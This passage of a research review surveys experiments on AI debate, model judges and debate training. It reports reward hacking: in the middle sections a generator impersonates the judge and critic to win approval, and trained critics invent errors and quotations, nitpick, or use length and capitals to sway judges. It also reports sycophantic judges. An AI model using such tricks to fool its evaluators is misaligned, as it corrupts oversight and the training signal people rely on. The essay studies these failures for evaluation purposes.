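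The researchers also used prompts to give model judges a true or a false general belief, to imitate the human participants. Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, so hearing the truth defended seems to have entrenched them. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

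Rahman and colleagues found that model judges consistently did better with debate than with consultancy. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people, and 78.5% when it had a persona modelled on a participant and the debaters knew about the persona. The researchers see this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI systems. I'm cautious about that because GPT-4o was also the debater, and the published claims being debated may have been in its training data.

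One likely reason the results differ is how much the judge already knew. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters sources to cite, whereas the models in the newer experiment probably knew most of the facts already. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. The claim in their paper's title, that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is a bit too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 clearly improved.

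Panels of seven model judges were also no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of Sonnet 4 copies, discussion pushed judges towards the majority view, and a correct minority gave in more often than an incorrect one. In seven-judge panels that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

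### Better advocates win more cases

Legal disputes often have no known correct answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) deliberately chose 15 such disputes. All were appeals from the United States, Ireland, or England and Wales in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers had reached opposite conclusions. Four models of varying skill wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases, each time with arguments by two different models.

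Since every advocate model appeared at random on either side, each should win half its cases if the judge ignores the quality of advocacy. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability, for a pair of advocates, as the distance from an even split:

persuadability = |wins of first advocate − wins of second| ÷ (2 × number of cases)

This measure is the stronger advocate's win rate minus 50%. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, it won 63% to over 90%. So with DeepSeek's chat model as judge, a party could greatly improve its chances on the same facts and law by using a better model to write its brief.

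A low score can mean that a judge is independent or that it decides at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties, using the pair of advocates with the largest difference in skill. In the other, they showed each judge a single argument against the conclusion it had reached without seeing any arguments.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, on average | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
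|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano seems to have been close to guessing when it heard two competing arguments. It changed its verdict more than half the time when the parties swapped places, and almost any one-sided argument swayed it. Its score in the first column, the lowest in the table, is therefore weak evidence of independence. GPT-5.1 also has a low score, but its verdicts were much more stable, which suggests that it was forming its own view.

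In the one-sided test, Sonnet 4.5 reversed its earlier decision 55% of the time when the prompt included that decision followed by an argument against it, compared with 11% when the prompt included only the argument. The model may have been sycophantic, treating the argument as a user's objection. Hearing two opposed parties removes most of the pressure to agree, because the judge can't agree with both. This advantage over consultancy is separate from any help in finding errors.

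Judges were right to favor the better advocates if those advocates raised legal points that the others missed. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real parties had made, then had each argue against a copy of itself without the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only one of these differences was significant on its own. Content therefore has some effect on who wins, but it probably doesn't fully explain the gap between strong and weak advocates, because giving all of them the summary hardly narrowed it.

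Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, slightly better than chance, so the human comparison was inconclusive. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, where the model judges consistently placed it. Among the model judges, all four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more arguments, and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

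### Rhetoric with the facts held fixed

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues isolated the effect of presentation more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one agent accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote only one side's turns to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. There were four kinds of rewriting: putting favourable information early to anchor the reader, adding length, using logical fallacies, and using technical jargon. The manipulated side was the truthful one in half of the rewritten debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

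The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which technique works.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore reflect less the effect of ordinary rhetoric than what a debater could achieve by testing its speeches on models first, which is a realistic worry. Two of the techniques also changed more than style. The longer version, for example, included an extra supporting reason, which a judge may reasonably give weight to.

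People were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This effect looks larger than that of the rhetoric. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Suttle and Lillis avoided this problem by reversing the order of the same arguments.

Of the 88 people who could say afterwards which side had used the technique, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. Recognising a trick may help people resist it. But they were asked after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side manipulative once they have rejected it. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other explanations.

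Emotional appeals seem to work less well on models. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a moving statement by the defendant. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. The statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models, but the shifts were at most 0.6 on a severity scale from 0 to 15. Many models also became harsher about as often as they became more lenient, so some of the changes may be noise that any second run would produce. No prosecutor answered the statement, so this is only a side comparison, but it suggests that a skilled advocate's advantage before a model judge comes from something other than pity.

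### Whether a judge checks what the parties say

*The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compared two advocates with and without a model judge on contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups, each using a single model for every role. This result is useful to a developer who already has two advocates, but it doesn't show that two advocates and a judge do better than one agent that reads the contract.

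A judge also has duties in handling what the parties submit, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether models carry them out. They took 120 US Supreme Court cases and planted a false claim in one side's oral argument about the case's procedural history, such as what the lower court had decided. The judge agent could open the correct case record. Eight models wrote 3,832 rulings, and only 2.9% repeated the false claim as true.

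The figure may even be too high, because human readers confirmed only 5 of the 15 such rulings in a sample. But these are well-known public cases, so a model could have avoided the error by remembering the case without checking anything. It could not rely on memory in a private contract dispute.

A party might also expect a judge to correct a false statement openly, but with a plain prompt only 9% of rulings did so. This rose to 25% when the prompt listed the judge's duties. For Claude Opus 5, it rose from 53% to 84%. Most of the other rulings either stated the true fact without comment or didn't mention it. An advocate who misstates the record before such a judge therefore usually gains nothing but isn't exposed.

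The same models did much worse when there was no simple fact to look up. Xie and colleagues also had them play a parliamentary committee chair reporting what witnesses said. With a plain prompt, 47% of the claims they cited were missing both limitations the witness had given, although human readers differed widely on what counted as leaving one out. As chairs deciding on scientific papers, the models followed a majority of vague reviews 48% of the time when that majority contradicted the paper's real outcome. They would have gone against that outcome 31% of the time after reading the paper alone, so the vague reviews did influence them. Prompts that spelled out the chair's duties reduced both failures.

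In the dispute over the late packaging machine, these results suggest that a judge with access to the file would probably not repeat a wrong delivery date given by the seller's agent. If the agent said that the flood "may" have been unforeseeable, the judge might well drop the "may". The experiment did not test whether a judge would notice an omission shared by both sides, like the missing Article 47.

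### Telling good arguments from skilled ones

A judge should be responsive to sound new points but not susceptible to a better style when the points are the same. Persuadability, as Suttle and Lillis measure it, mixes the two. If a strong advocate wins 70% of cases, the judge may be recognising better legal arguments or just favouring better prose. Appeals that divided real courts have no right answer to check the verdicts against.

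A test that separates them needs disputes with known answers and two kinds of edit. The first adds a decisive and correct point to the right side's brief, such as Article 47 and its requirement of a reasonable deadline, and keeps the length and style the same. The second rewrites a brief in a more polished style and keeps every point the same. The researchers apply it to the right side in some runs and to the wrong side in others, as Liu and colleagues did. This gives two numbers:

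responsiveness = accuracy with the decisive point − accuracy without it

susceptibility = ½ × (accuracy when the right side has the polish − accuracy when the wrong side has it)

The 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues report are a version of the second number. Here are four invented judges, with polish added only to briefs that contain the decisive point:

| Judge | Without the point | With the point | Right side polished | Wrong side polished | Responsiveness | Susceptibility |
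|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 60% | 85% | 86% | 84% | 25 | 1 |
| Impressionable | 60% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Already knows the answer | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

A strong advocate who supplies both the missing point and the polish would win more often before either of the first two judges, but only the attentive judge decides well. The last two judges score the same on both measures but differ in accuracy. Accuracy can't be measured when a dispute has no known answer, but running each case several times and reversing the order of the briefs would at least identify the judge who is guessing.

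The test also needs a false point that sounds as good as the true one, such as the claim that Article 79 stops the buyer from ending the contract. A judge who is swayed as much by this claim as by the point about Article 47 is only counting arguments, as the Qwen judges may have been. The main expense would be hiring lawyers to confirm that a polished brief makes the same points as the plain one. Each pair of briefs would need several readers because the two law graduates disagreed so often.

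## What happens when the agents are trained to win

Almost all the agents described so far were assigned a side by a prompt and faced no penalty when a judge decided against them. Training them to win, as Irving and colleagues proposed, makes them more like the economists' paid advocates, but it also encourages them to learn what the judge wrongly accepts.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. When no program can check the answers, developers can use another language model as a judge to score them, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model can then raise its score by solving the problem or by misleading the judge into scoring a bad answer highly. Misleading the judge is a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring.

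A judge that does well with untrained agents may still be easy to hack. Suppose it always falls for a certain trick, but an untrained model uses the trick in only 1% of its answers. The trick lowers the judge's measured accuracy by one percentage point at most. In training, a batch of 256 answers would include two or three that use it, and each reward makes it more common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call this rate the trick's exposure:

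exposure = answers per training step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Researchers trained a small model on maths problems, and it learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Testing the judge alone would therefore often have pointed to the wrong trick. The researchers had made the tricks more common beforehand, because the model otherwise used them too rarely to learn any within 300 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how often hacking happens naturally.

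The classic proofs about debate assume that the debaters know what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts. It constructs problems that opposed debaters can never learn but cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can do this because they can choose arguments for what the verdict will teach them, instead of choosing arguments to win. Wrong verdicts can also make learning much harder. Some problems that take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge take at least a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. These results are worst cases for idealised learners and may not be typical.

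### One model plays both sides

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can keep a model from hacking its judge. The team works at Google DeepMind and includes several researchers from the 2024 experiments on debate without training. Each round of their debate has four steps:

1. A generator reads a competition-style maths problem and writes a solution with a final answer.
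2. A critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique.
3. A judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.

A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both generator and critic and is trained on both roles together. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

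If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If another solution to the same problem wins only two votes, that solution gets 0.25. Training will make the first kind of solution more likely, even if the second is right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge scored the generator's solution without hearing a critic. In the other, a program rewarded the generator for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

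### Measuring a fooled judge

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the right answers that the judge approves and the wrong ones it rejects, while FP and FN count its false positives and false negatives. The MCC is phi under another name, but here a high value is good because it means that the verdicts follow the truth. Three invented judges, each with 70 right and 30 wrong answers, show how it works:

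| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Generator's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 7 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The reward rises when the generator fools the judge and falls when the critic fools the judge, but the MCC drops in both cases. A small drop doesn't prove hacking. If the first judge kept the same error rates while the generator improved to 90 right answers out of 100, the MCC would fall to 0.56. The clearest sign of hacking is a reward that rises while accuracy falls.

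Without a critic, the generator learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic in its solutions. It did so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these solutions was for a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator counted only orders in which letter 9 comes first after lunch, and answered 128. It then added approving comments written as if by the critic and the judge. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive in the afternoon after some of the other letters have been typed. The judge repeated the generator's reasoning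 and approved the answer.

With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with verified answers. The claim that debate recovered 45% of the gap comes from dividing its gain by the largest gain available, using the unrounded figures:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

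So "45% of the gap" is about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the lack of a later decline more important, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. They also acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the lead look more certain than it is.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to cheat. Running the version without a critic at the same slow rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the opponent.

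### The reward overrides the role

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic one of two roles. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that changed the answer. The other prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without admitting that the solution seemed right.

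After training, both critics behaved the same way, rarely conceding and quibbling over ambiguities in the problem as well as pointing out real gaps. They did this because their reward depends on the votes they win. If an honest critic confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the generator, the critic gets nothing. If it objects that the problem never said whether the numbers were real or complex, and this wins one vote, it gets 0.125. Training therefore turns the honest broker into an advocate, even though its prompt describes misleading the judge as a failure.

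This is the result that matters most for assigned roles, but the evidence for it is limited. Only one of the four debate runs used the strongest-case prompt, and the comparison depends on a partly automated reading of the transcripts.

In a further experiment, the researchers told the generator to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the usual peak, because right answers earned more reward. But the critic, when told to deceive a weakened judge, kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, because deceiving that judge earned reward. Agents seem to keep following a prompted role through training only if doing so doesn't reduce their reward.

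### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials without a length limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe longer critiques, so the critic could win without finding a mistake. The critic also has the advantage of writing after seeing the solution, while the generator has to prepare for any objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these trials. The generator gains nothing from a correct answer if the critic wins regardless.

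The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still think privately for as long as it needed. Short critiques were enough to explain some real errors. In one debate, the critic showed in under 100 words that the generator's supposed minimum value was impossible to reach. But a subtle error may take more words to explain to a weak judge, and the limit didn't stop the critic from using bold type and capitals. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict it.

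Lack of knowledge only partly explains the critic's difficulty. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it using the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy, or that the judge may be too hard to sway.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers would discard it after training and use only the generator's first answer. That reason doesn't apply when a lawyer or a doctor will read the critique, because a critic that helped train a good generator may still be an unreliable reviewer.

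Letting the generator rebut the critic helped when the judge was weakened, but early trials found no benefit with the normal judge. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Adding a rebuttal kept the MCC higher and brought accuracy nearly back to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge, even though the generator's replies also used capital letters and accusations.

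### Why other training experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on maths with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with baseless objections. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, in forced-side debate about short stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

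| Experiment | Task | Who has a fixed side | What improved | What agents learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Hard competition maths | The critic | The generator's accuracy | Critics nitpicked, but the judge stayed fairly reliable |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier maths | The critic | The generator's accuracy | Critics misled the judge |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Stories that the judge couldn't read | Both debaters | The judge's accuracy | Debaters quoted more of the story |

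The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because the DeepMind critic also took over when its output had no length limit. Problem difficulty could explain some of the remaining difference. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of its problems, so they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic has few real errors to report when most solutions are correct, and it may miss those errors if its reasoning is kept short.

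Accuracy can still rise while the critic misleads the judge. If right solutions win two votes in eight and wrong ones win one, the judge rejects most right solutions, but the generator gets a higher reward for being right. Once both kinds win the same number of votes, the reward no longer favors right solutions.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half the time, so training could not teach the debaters to choose better answers. They instead measured whether the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, picked the right side. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

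The debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself. Quotations helped because the judge couldn't see the story, whereas the maths judges saw the whole problem.

Debate seems to have helped the judge mostly by presenting both cases, not by having the debaters refute each other. Across the training checkpoints, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read a case for each side from consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which the debaters couldn't reply to each other, did as well as two-turn debates. Training against an opponent may still have discouraged empty repetition.

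It also isn't settled whether the critic needs training. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that a fixed critic was enough when it imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming tasks, selecting solutions without a critic made them less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no measurable further gain. This method can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas real training can develop a trick that works on every problem. A fixed critic may therefore work under mild pressure but fail under stronger pressure. The main tests also used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better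 critic.

### Beyond mathematics

Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a solution could count as right even if its reasoning was faulty. They have not yet shown that debate training works on questions whose answers no one can look up, which is where developers would need it most. Carro and colleagues trained no models, but they also take their mixed results with model judges as a warning about fully automated training.

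One attempt outside mathematics failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play the prover and the estimator from the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, using questions about long stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach. That may be right, but the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Because the models couldn't yet play their roles, the experiment is a poor test of whether winning under the protocol leads to the truth.

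Complaints about ambiguous wording would be harder to judge in legal work than in mathematics, where the judge can often dismiss them as nitpicks. In the dispute over the late packaging machine, the meaning of "expected" is a real issue, so a critic could raise many plausible ambiguities and the judge would have trouble telling which ones mattered. Training also gives no reward for a point that neither agent raises. If the generator and the critic never mention Article 47 and the judge doesn't notice the omission, they can train for thousands of rounds without learning to cite it.

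Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models with a weaker judge on such tasks and using a stronger model's verdict as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal hacking that the stronger model can detect. It would miss errors that both judges share, so people would still need to check a sample of the cases where the judges agree.

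## How to test an adversarial setup fairly

Adding an opponent to a system also adds computing time, another attempt at the problem and more text for the judge to read. Each of these can raise accuracy whichever side the new agent takes, so a fair test has to give the same additions to the system it is compared with.

Early evidence for round-table debate shows how hard it is to test debate fairly. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. After two rounds of debate, the agents got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that didn't exchange answers. On school maths problems, the figures were 85.0%, 77.0% and 81.0%.

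The vote seems to have counted one answer per agent, while debate produced at least six answers. Three more votes might not have matched debate in arithmetic, since the first three scored only 2 points higher than a single agent. But debate's 4-point lead in school maths is about the size of each score's standard error, and more votes could have reduced it.

### What to hold constant

A comparison should match the amount of compute, the number of answers sampled, the evidence, the order of speakers and the length of the arguments. Compute should include the tokens a model reads, because debaters reread each other's answers in every round. A debate can therefore use several times as much compute as a vote in which the models write the same amount.

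Reading also uses up room for reasoning. In the theory set out in *Think More or Read More?* (2026), each agent has a fixed number of tokens for everything:

room to reason = budget − fixed costs − (number of agents − 1) × length of one answer

When three agents debate with answers of 1,000 tokens each, every debater uses 2,000 tokens to read the other agents' answers. An independent voter could use those tokens to work on the problem. If more reasoning never lowers accuracy, voting does at least as well as debate, unless reading other answers raises the best accuracy a model could reach with unlimited tokens. That might happen if another agent noticed something the model would never find alone.

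The evidence shown to the judge is harder to match. In the experiments on long stories, debaters could quote passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see. A fair baseline would be a search program that shows the judge as many passages as the debaters do.

To rule out an effect of order, researchers can run every case in both orders or have both sides write at the same time. Elasky and colleagues had both sides write at the same time, so neither saw the other's speech for a round before finishing its own. To control for length, Carro and colleagues gave both debaters the same word limit and told them not to end with a summary, which would only have repeated their arguments.

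### Debate against a vote

Comparing votes taken before and after a discussion shows the discussion's effect. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made this comparison in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with ten teams of three agents, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions for all ten teams and on general exam questions for seven, but raised it on school maths for six. The worst result came from a team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on the exam questions fell from 40% to 28%.

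This comparison favours debate, which used three times as many answers as the first vote. Agents abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, and promising them a reward for correct answers didn't fix this. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model tested, hardly changed either way, so weak models that can't tell a good argument from a bad one may cause much of the harm.

Forced-side debate did worse in an experiment on finding mistakes in GPT-4's answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared it with debate that seeks consensus and with a collaborative kind, in which agents add missing evidence and concede correct points. Their main score, F2, resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall, here the share of mistaken answers that a system flags:

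F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The table gives averages over ten runs. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair of models | Better model alone | Forced-side | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
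| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Chen and colleagues blame the incentive to win, which led forced-side debaters to invent evidence and overstate their case. But F2 also rewards a judge for flagging many answers. If 60% of the answers contained a mistake, flagging every answer would score 88, higher than any score in the table. In a single run on one task, the published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini flagged 98% of the mistaken answers when it worked alone and 64% after a forced-side debate with Llama. Precision barely changed (66% and 67%), so the judge flagged fewer answers but was no better at choosing which ones to flag.

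The collaborative agents debated only the cases on which they first disagreed. Applying the same rule to forced-side debate narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With equal compute, collaborative debate also beat repeated votes by one model and votes by both. Voting by both models levelled off at about 82, so collaborative debate's advantage over a vote that uses little compute is probably small.

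*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which found no such advantage for ordinary round-table debate. The experiment tested 23 small open models from eleven developers. It compared a three-round debate among three agents, which produced nine answers, with a vote over nine independent answers by the same model.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote |
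|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It never reliably beat the vote, and it did worse than the vote on common-sense questions. It also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly for rereading.

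Using different models helped, but voting did at least as well as debate without any discussion. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% and voting among the same models averaged 89.4%. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting.

During the discussions, agents corrected wrong answers about twice as often as they abandoned right ones, the reverse of what Wynn and colleagues found. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2% in a test on ten mixed teams. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that extra rounds improved results little, while extra agents generally helped.

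Some modified forms of debate still beat voting when both use the same number of model calls. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine answers, and its version of debate had higher average accuracy on all three models tested. That version also gives agents a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence. Testing a vote with the same memory would show whether the discussion caused the improvement.

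### Why discussion can waste a mixed team

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) suggest that mixed teams do poorly because agents' solutions become more alike once they read each other's work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 optimisation problems that a program could score from 0 to 1, such as finding a short route through many cities. Each model was best at some of the problems. After agents read each other's full solutions, the average distance between their attempts fell from 0.315 to 0.229. Compared with independent attempts, debate raised the scores of same-model teams by 0.012 and lowered those of mixed teams by 0.078.

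Criticism helped mixed teams when a fault was easy to find. In one task, agents had to pack valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, and a critic could name an item to remove. Mixed teams produced a valid packing in 10 of 10 debates, compared with 2 of 10 for same-model teams. In another task, agents had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, and a violation could be hard to spot among the many combinations. Mixed teams produced a valid set in 0 of 10 debates, compared with 6 of 10 for same-model teams.

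This is only a promising hypothesis, because it rests on two such tasks with ten runs per condition. The general advantage of using different models also depended heavily on one problem. Still, the hypothesis fits the earlier finding that opponents help when they point to something specific that the judge can check.

### The same question in law

In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,250 yes/no questions, four fifths of them legal, in several setups. In one, modelled on a court, a plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", and a judge decided. This took four model calls per question, compared with nine for a round-table debate and one for a single agent. The average F1 scores of all the setups were within 1.5 points of each other, so the extra calls barely improved performance.

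Each multi-agent system disagreed with the single agent on roughly 7.5% to 10% of the questions. The court was right in 47.0% of its disagreements and the round table in 51.9%. Steging and colleagues see this as a sign that several agents can solve questions that one can't. But two runs of the single agent would also disagree sometimes, and each would be right in about half of those cases. Without a repeat run of the single agent, the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement the roles caused.

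Wrong "no" answers made up 82% of the single agent's mistakes but only 66% of the court's. Steging and colleagues suggest that the court's polarised roles may explain the difference. The speaking order could also explain it, because the side arguing for "yes" spoke both first and last. Having the defendant open and close half the debates would separate the two explanations.

A second legal experiment seems more favourable to debate. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked three expert personas 264 questions about whether an article of Japan's Civil Code supports a statement.

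| Model | Vote over three answers | Debate until consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The vote was a weak baseline. It used only three answers, and the researchers set the models' randomness so low that these answers probably differed very little. Several single-agent tests gave exactly the same accuracy in all three runs. A vote among nearly identical answers can't correct much, so a fairer baseline would have used nine answers with more variety.

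Every agent failed on 17% to 24% of the questions. Most of these questions required legal knowledge that wasn't in the supplied text, and none of the agents could provide it because they all ran on the same model.

These comparisons are of limited use for legal work because a program can count votes for short answers such as "yes" or 704, but not for a brief. The nearest equivalent is to run one agent several times and keep the provisions or objections that appear in at least two runs.

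### How measurement misleads

A system can look good because its designers report only one of its two error rates. The fine-tuned judge convicted almost no innocent people once it had a defence lawyer, but it also acquitted nearly everyone who was guilty.

That judge's results also show that synthetic test cases can mislead. Without the lawyer, it convicted 9.29% of innocent defendants in one set of rewritten Chinese cases, which were like those it was trained on. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* reports that it convicted 82.93% of defendants in real Korean acquittals. The change of country may account for part of the difference, but the model had probably also learned to recognise rewritten cases.

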